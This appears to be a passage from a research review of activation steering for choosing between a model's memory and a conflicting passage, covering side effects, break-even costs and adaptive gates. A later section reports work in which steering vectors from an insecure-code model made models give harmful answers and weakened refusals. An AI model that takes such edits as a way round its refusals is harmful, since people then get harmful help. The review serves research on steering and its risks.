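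The same size check works for steering between any two answers, including conflicting facts, although the tasks here are translation and grammar. If v is an average-difference vector, αv is by definition |α| times the size of the average natural difference, so Lou and colleagues' vector would pass at α = 1. Results that appear only at much larger strengths are weak evidence about how the unedited model chooses.

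### An edit that later steps build on

Shih, Winnicki and Darve also built a case where an edit clearly did change something the model uses. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at a token where the model had written this bit so that the activation encoded the opposite value, and left the text unchanged.

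The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly. The edit therefore gave the model a state to work from rather than the answer itself. In models not trained on the intermediate states, a probe could read the bit from that token just as easily, but the edit had no effect beyond chance.

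A function vector for the first version of the task produced the intended next state 64% of the time, somewhat less often than the successful edit. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the successful edit used, so it mostly changed the activations in other directions.

A comparable test for authority would be to ask the edited model both what colour the grass is and how reliable the claim about the grass is. If a swap changed the colour the model states but not its judgement of reliability, the direction would probably be acting on the choice of answer and not on the model's representation of authority.

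## Effects on behaviour that was not meant to change

Later layers read whatever an edit leaves in the residual stream, so an edit that changes "London" to "Warsaw" can change other outputs too. For a choice between facts, four kinds of side effect matter:

- The model may give wrong answers when there is no conflict. Experimenters can measure this by applying the edit to questions that the unedited model answers correctly.
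- It may lose related facts, such as Poland's currency or Niels Cavalli's employer. A test would ask about other facts on the same subject with the edit in place.
- It may write less fluently or reason less well. Researchers measure fluency with perplexity or another model's ratings, and general ability with benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- It may behave differently in ways unrelated to facts, for example by becoming wordier or by complying with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Another model usually rates the outputs for this.

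Experiments on conflicting facts have tested for some of these effects more than others. Several included questions without a conflict. PH3 slightly lowered accuracy on them, for example, and strengthening two attention heads in GPT-2 small made it less likely to repeat true statements. There is less evidence about related facts. Pham and colleagues didn't check whether a model could still name Niels's employer. The closest test is by Park and colleagues, who found that removing temporal heads hardly affected undated facts.

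Farahani and colleagues used perplexity to assess fluency, and found that it rose sharply when they steered towards recall. Anand and colleagues say that ContextFocus preserves fluency, but over half of its outputs were repetitive at twice their chosen strength. Lou and colleagues also ran two tests of how well models follow instructions about format and content. Their vector raised the scores slightly, but JuICE lowered them by 0.7 to 2.6 points in all four models on both tests. The best evidence on refusals comes from steering towards other behaviours.

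### Questions without a conflict

Lou and colleagues applied their average-difference vector to questions with no conflicting passage. They had kept only questions that the model answered correctly without an edit, so its accuracy before the edit was 100% by selection. They don't say which model they tested.

| Dataset | Accuracy, steering to memory | Accuracy, steering to context |
|---|---|---|
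| ParaConflict | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 88.8% | 91.7% |

On average, steering towards memory cost 12% of the correct answers and steering towards the context cost 11%. It may seem odd that a push towards memory makes a model lose memorised answers. But the vector is μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>, the average activation for questions alone minus the average with a false passage. A question alone already has an average activation of μ<sub>Q</sub>, so the edit moves it to

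μ<sub>Q</sub> + α(μ<sub>Q</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>),

which overshoots. Steering towards the context has a different problem. With α = −1 the average becomes μ<sub>P</sub>, as though the prompt contained a passage, but there is no passage to copy from.

Some of the loss is probably general damage. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lou and colleagues report the number of valid outputs with and without the edit on prompts that did contain a conflict. In three of the eight combinations of dataset and direction, the edit left more than 90% of the original number of valid outputs, and the accuracies in the table are above 91%. In the other five, it left only 67% to 76%, and the accuracies are between 81% and 89%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't define "valid" and the valid-output counts and accuracies may come from different models.

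The test counts only losses, because it leaves out questions the model originally got wrong, which the edit might have corrected. The prompts seem to have been questions without passages, since the starting accuracy was exactly 100%. A program could avoid those losses by switching the edit off whenever the prompt contains no passage. Passages that agree with the model's memory would be a more useful test, because a program can't as easily tell them from false ones.

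### The cost when conflicts are rare

Suppose a system applies the edit to every prompt, and a share q of its prompts contain a conflict. If the edit raises accuracy by G on those prompts and lowers it by L on the rest, overall accuracy changes by

qG − (1 − q)L.

The edit's total gain equals its total loss when q = L / (G + L). The table gives this share for each dataset, using the gains from Lou and colleagues' transfer tests on Llama 3.1 8B. These values rely on the assumptions that the losses above apply to the same model and that the edit always favours the correct source.

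| Dataset | Break-even share, steering to memory | Break-even share, steering to context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 3% | 61% |
| MacNoise | 58% | 65% |
| MemoTrap | 64% | 28% |
| CounterFact | 78% | 92% |

For example, if a system receives 10,000 questions, 200 of them with a false passage, steering towards memory corrects about 28 answers and spoils about 1,880, based on the MacNoise figures. Even with the better ParaConflict figures, it corrects 136 and spoils 196. It would spoil somewhat fewer in practice, because no model knows the answer to all 9,800 ordinary questions. Still, an edit that is always on makes sense only where conflicts are common, or where a planted falsehood does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

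### Many behaviours at once

Research on steering in general has measured a wider range of side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a given concept in their answers. The methods included prompting and fine-tuning, and most were tested on 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The study also used benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests.

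Side effects and the intended effect generally both grew as α rose. In both models, any activation edit that made the model express the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline did also had larger side effects overall than prompting. One strong method, A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept rating by 1.3 points in the larger model. Its side effects averaged 12% of a measure's range across eleven measures. The table shows some of the ratings for the smaller model.

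| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering with the average-difference vector, which is built the same way as Lou and colleagues' vector, reduced both the relevance and the fluency of the model's text by nearly as much as it strengthened the concept. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept was strengthened by the same amount, but both losses more than doubled.

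These figures probably overstate how much steering a factual choice harms other behaviour. Making a model express a concept changes the content of its whole answer, whereas Lou and colleagues edited one token to change one name or date. Yang and colleagues also made every single-layer edit at layer 20, which may suit some methods better than others. The advantage of prompting is more likely to hold for factual conflicts, since rewording the prompt worked almost as well as ContextFocus there too.

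*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. The researchers computed an average-difference vector for each of 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and detecting harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors worked. They steered with each working vector at five strengths, all below the level at which the text broke down. Another model then rated every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

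For each pair, they fitted a line relating the rating of behaviour j to the strength of steering towards behaviour i. The size of the side effect is

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>,

where M<sub>ij</sub> is the slope and w<sub>i</sub> is the width of the range of strengths. If a rating rises by 0.05 per unit of α and the range runs from −2 to 2, for instance, the side effect is 0.2 points.

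Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. In this pattern, vectors that made answers more elaborate tended to raise initiative and depth of explanation and to reduce concision, and other vectors did the reverse.

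Comparing the vectors in advance predicts these effects poorly. The similarity between two vectors is symmetric, but the side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, yet steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation. A low similarity to the direction associated with refusals did not indicate that refusals would be unaffected.

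Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector v<sub>i</sub> changes as it passes through later layers. They used ordinary text to train a matrix W, which predicts a later activation from an earlier one, and a probe r<sub>j</sub> for each behaviour j. The predicted effect of v<sub>i</sub> on behaviour j is (Wv<sub>i</sub>) · r<sub>j</sub>. Among the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

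All these ratings come from a language model. A second model agreed closely with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. Side effects of a single-token factual edit could be much smaller, because these edits covered every token of the prompt and the answer, and the behaviours are mostly matters of style and conduct. However, one of Lou and colleagues' examples may show the same shift towards elaboration. The model that kept placing George V Coast in Africa gave a one-word answer without the edit, but at α = 3 it added that the region was of great scientific interest for its geology and geography.

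### Harmful answers and refusals

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector from a narrow task could make a model misbehave much more widely. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can have this effect. Cao and colleagues ran such a fine-tuned model and its original on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences between their activations. They added the resulting vectors to the original model's activations and gave it harmful requests unrelated to code. The table shows how often the answers on one benchmark were both harmful and coherent.

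| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

On a second benchmark, steering raised the rate to between 15% and 62%, again higher than the fine-tuned model's in every case. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at α = 1 to 37% at α = 2.5, then fell to zero at α = 5. Only 4 of 313 answers at α = 5 were coherent enough to count, so the fall was not a recovery. Conflict experiments can be misread in the same way, because a damaged model also stops giving the unwanted answer.

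This study provides little evidence about steering between facts, because its vectors came from models trained on bad examples and could encode what those models had learned. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. Cao and colleagues also summarise earlier work that is closer to steering between facts because its aims were harmless. In those studies, steering to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and even random vectors could weaken refusals.

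A vector that makes a model rely more on its prompt might also make it refuse fewer harmful requests, by making it more willing to do what the prompt asks. A simple test would be to apply the vector at its usual strength to a standard set of harmful requests and compare the refusal rate with that under a random vector of equal length.

### Weaker and narrower edits

The simplest remedy is to reduce the edit strength, α, and Lou and colleagues' figures suggest that they could have used weaker edits. On MacNoise, they chose a strength of 1.6 for Llama, which gave 72.4% memorised answers but cut the number of valid outputs from 1,047 to 749. At 1.2, the rate was almost the same, 71.1%, with 849 valid outputs. If these rates are shares of valid outputs, the weaker edit produced about 604 memorised answers and the stronger one about 542. At 2.0, only 159 valid outputs were left, a loss that is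 missed when α is chosen by the rate alone. A weaker edit also looks better on MemoTrap.

Even weak edits have side effects, but some are beneficial. Yang and colleagues found that steering at some low strengths improved scores unrelated to the target concept. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these improvements, so they came from the vector's particular direction rather than from any small disturbance.

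Editing fewer layers or tokens, another remedy, doesn't reliably prevent damage. Lou and colleagues edited only one layer and one token, and the model still lost up to 19% of its correct answers, partly because every later token can attend to the edited one. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, S-PSR edited one layer and A-PSR edited all of them. S-PSR had a smaller effect on the concept but reduced relevance and fluency more, perhaps because one large change does more damage than many small ones.

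### Edits that adapt to the prompt

The losses on ordinary questions would matter less if the edit acted only when it was needed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, trained a small gate for every MLP layer that adjusts the layer's output according to the current activation. Although the method, SHIFT, is meant for conflicts, it has no separate conflict detector and is always on. At each token, it multiplies the MLP output by

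g = 2 / (1 + e<sup>−(w · h + b)</sup>),

where h is the residual stream just before the MLP layer, and w and b are learned. Both start at zero, so g starts at 1 and the model is initially unchanged. If w · h + b later comes to −1, g is 0.54 and the layer contributes about half of its usual output. Qwen3-8B needs only 147,500 trained numbers for all its gates.

Training used reinforcement learning on some questions where only the model's memory was right and others where only the passage was right. The model earned a reward for giving the right answer in the required format. In one example, a passage falsely named Mike Pompeo as US national security adviser from 2018 to 2019. Qwen followed the passage without the gates, but with them it correctly answered "John Bolton".

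Across three question-answering datasets, SHIFT raised the share of outputs containing the right answer from 80.2% to 82.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 78.8% to 81.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the four smaller models gained much more, but Llama 3.2 3B gained only 0.6 points. The passages in these datasets normally contain the right answer, so the gains are little evidence of how well the models resist false passages.

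SHIFT's side effects look small. It lowered MMLU scores in all six models tested, but only by 0.01 to 0.94 points. These drops aren't directly comparable with the losses of 2% to 19% in Lou and colleagues' test, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in an MMLU score, while their test could record only losses. Even so, SHIFT edits every layer at every token, so its results suggest that training an edit to depend on the input and stay small may protect other abilities better than restricting where it acts.

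Li, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on the gate values for 1,200 questions to test whether the gates had learned to distinguish the two kinds of conflict. Given one question with a wrong passage and one with a wrong memory, the classifier ranked them correctly 83.2% of the time. They compare this with 50% before training, but all the gates equal 1 then, so no classifier could have done better than chance. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between them would misclassify about a quarter of the questions.

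The gates may also have learned to detect passages that don't answer the question, rather than which source to trust. A revised version of the paper, which renames the method SPARK, says the wrong passages are retrieved texts on a similar topic that don't contain the memorised answer. Many of them may not answer the question, and recognising those is easier than recognising the kind of passage an attacker would supply, which is fluent and gives a false answer.

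Detecting that two sources disagree doesn't show which one is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), which concerns decoding instead of activation edits, compares several signals for telling which one is right. It reports that checking whether the passage changes the model's top token was barely better than chance at separating cases where the passage should correct the model from those where the model should resist it. Signals that compared the model's confidence with and without the passage worked better. But a confident answer can still be wrong, and a persuasive false passage can raise confidence too.

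Detection errors are especially harmful when conflicts are rare. Probes on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B detected conflicts with about 90% accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of other prompts. In the system with 10,000 questions and 200 conflicts, it would flag 180 conflicts and 980 ordinary questions, so 84% of the edits would go to prompts that don't need them.

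With the ParaConflict figures, the edit now corrects about 123 answers and spoils 20, which is clearly better than leaving it on all the time. With the MacNoise figures, it corrects 25 and spoils 188, and it would break even only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 1.3% of ordinary questions.
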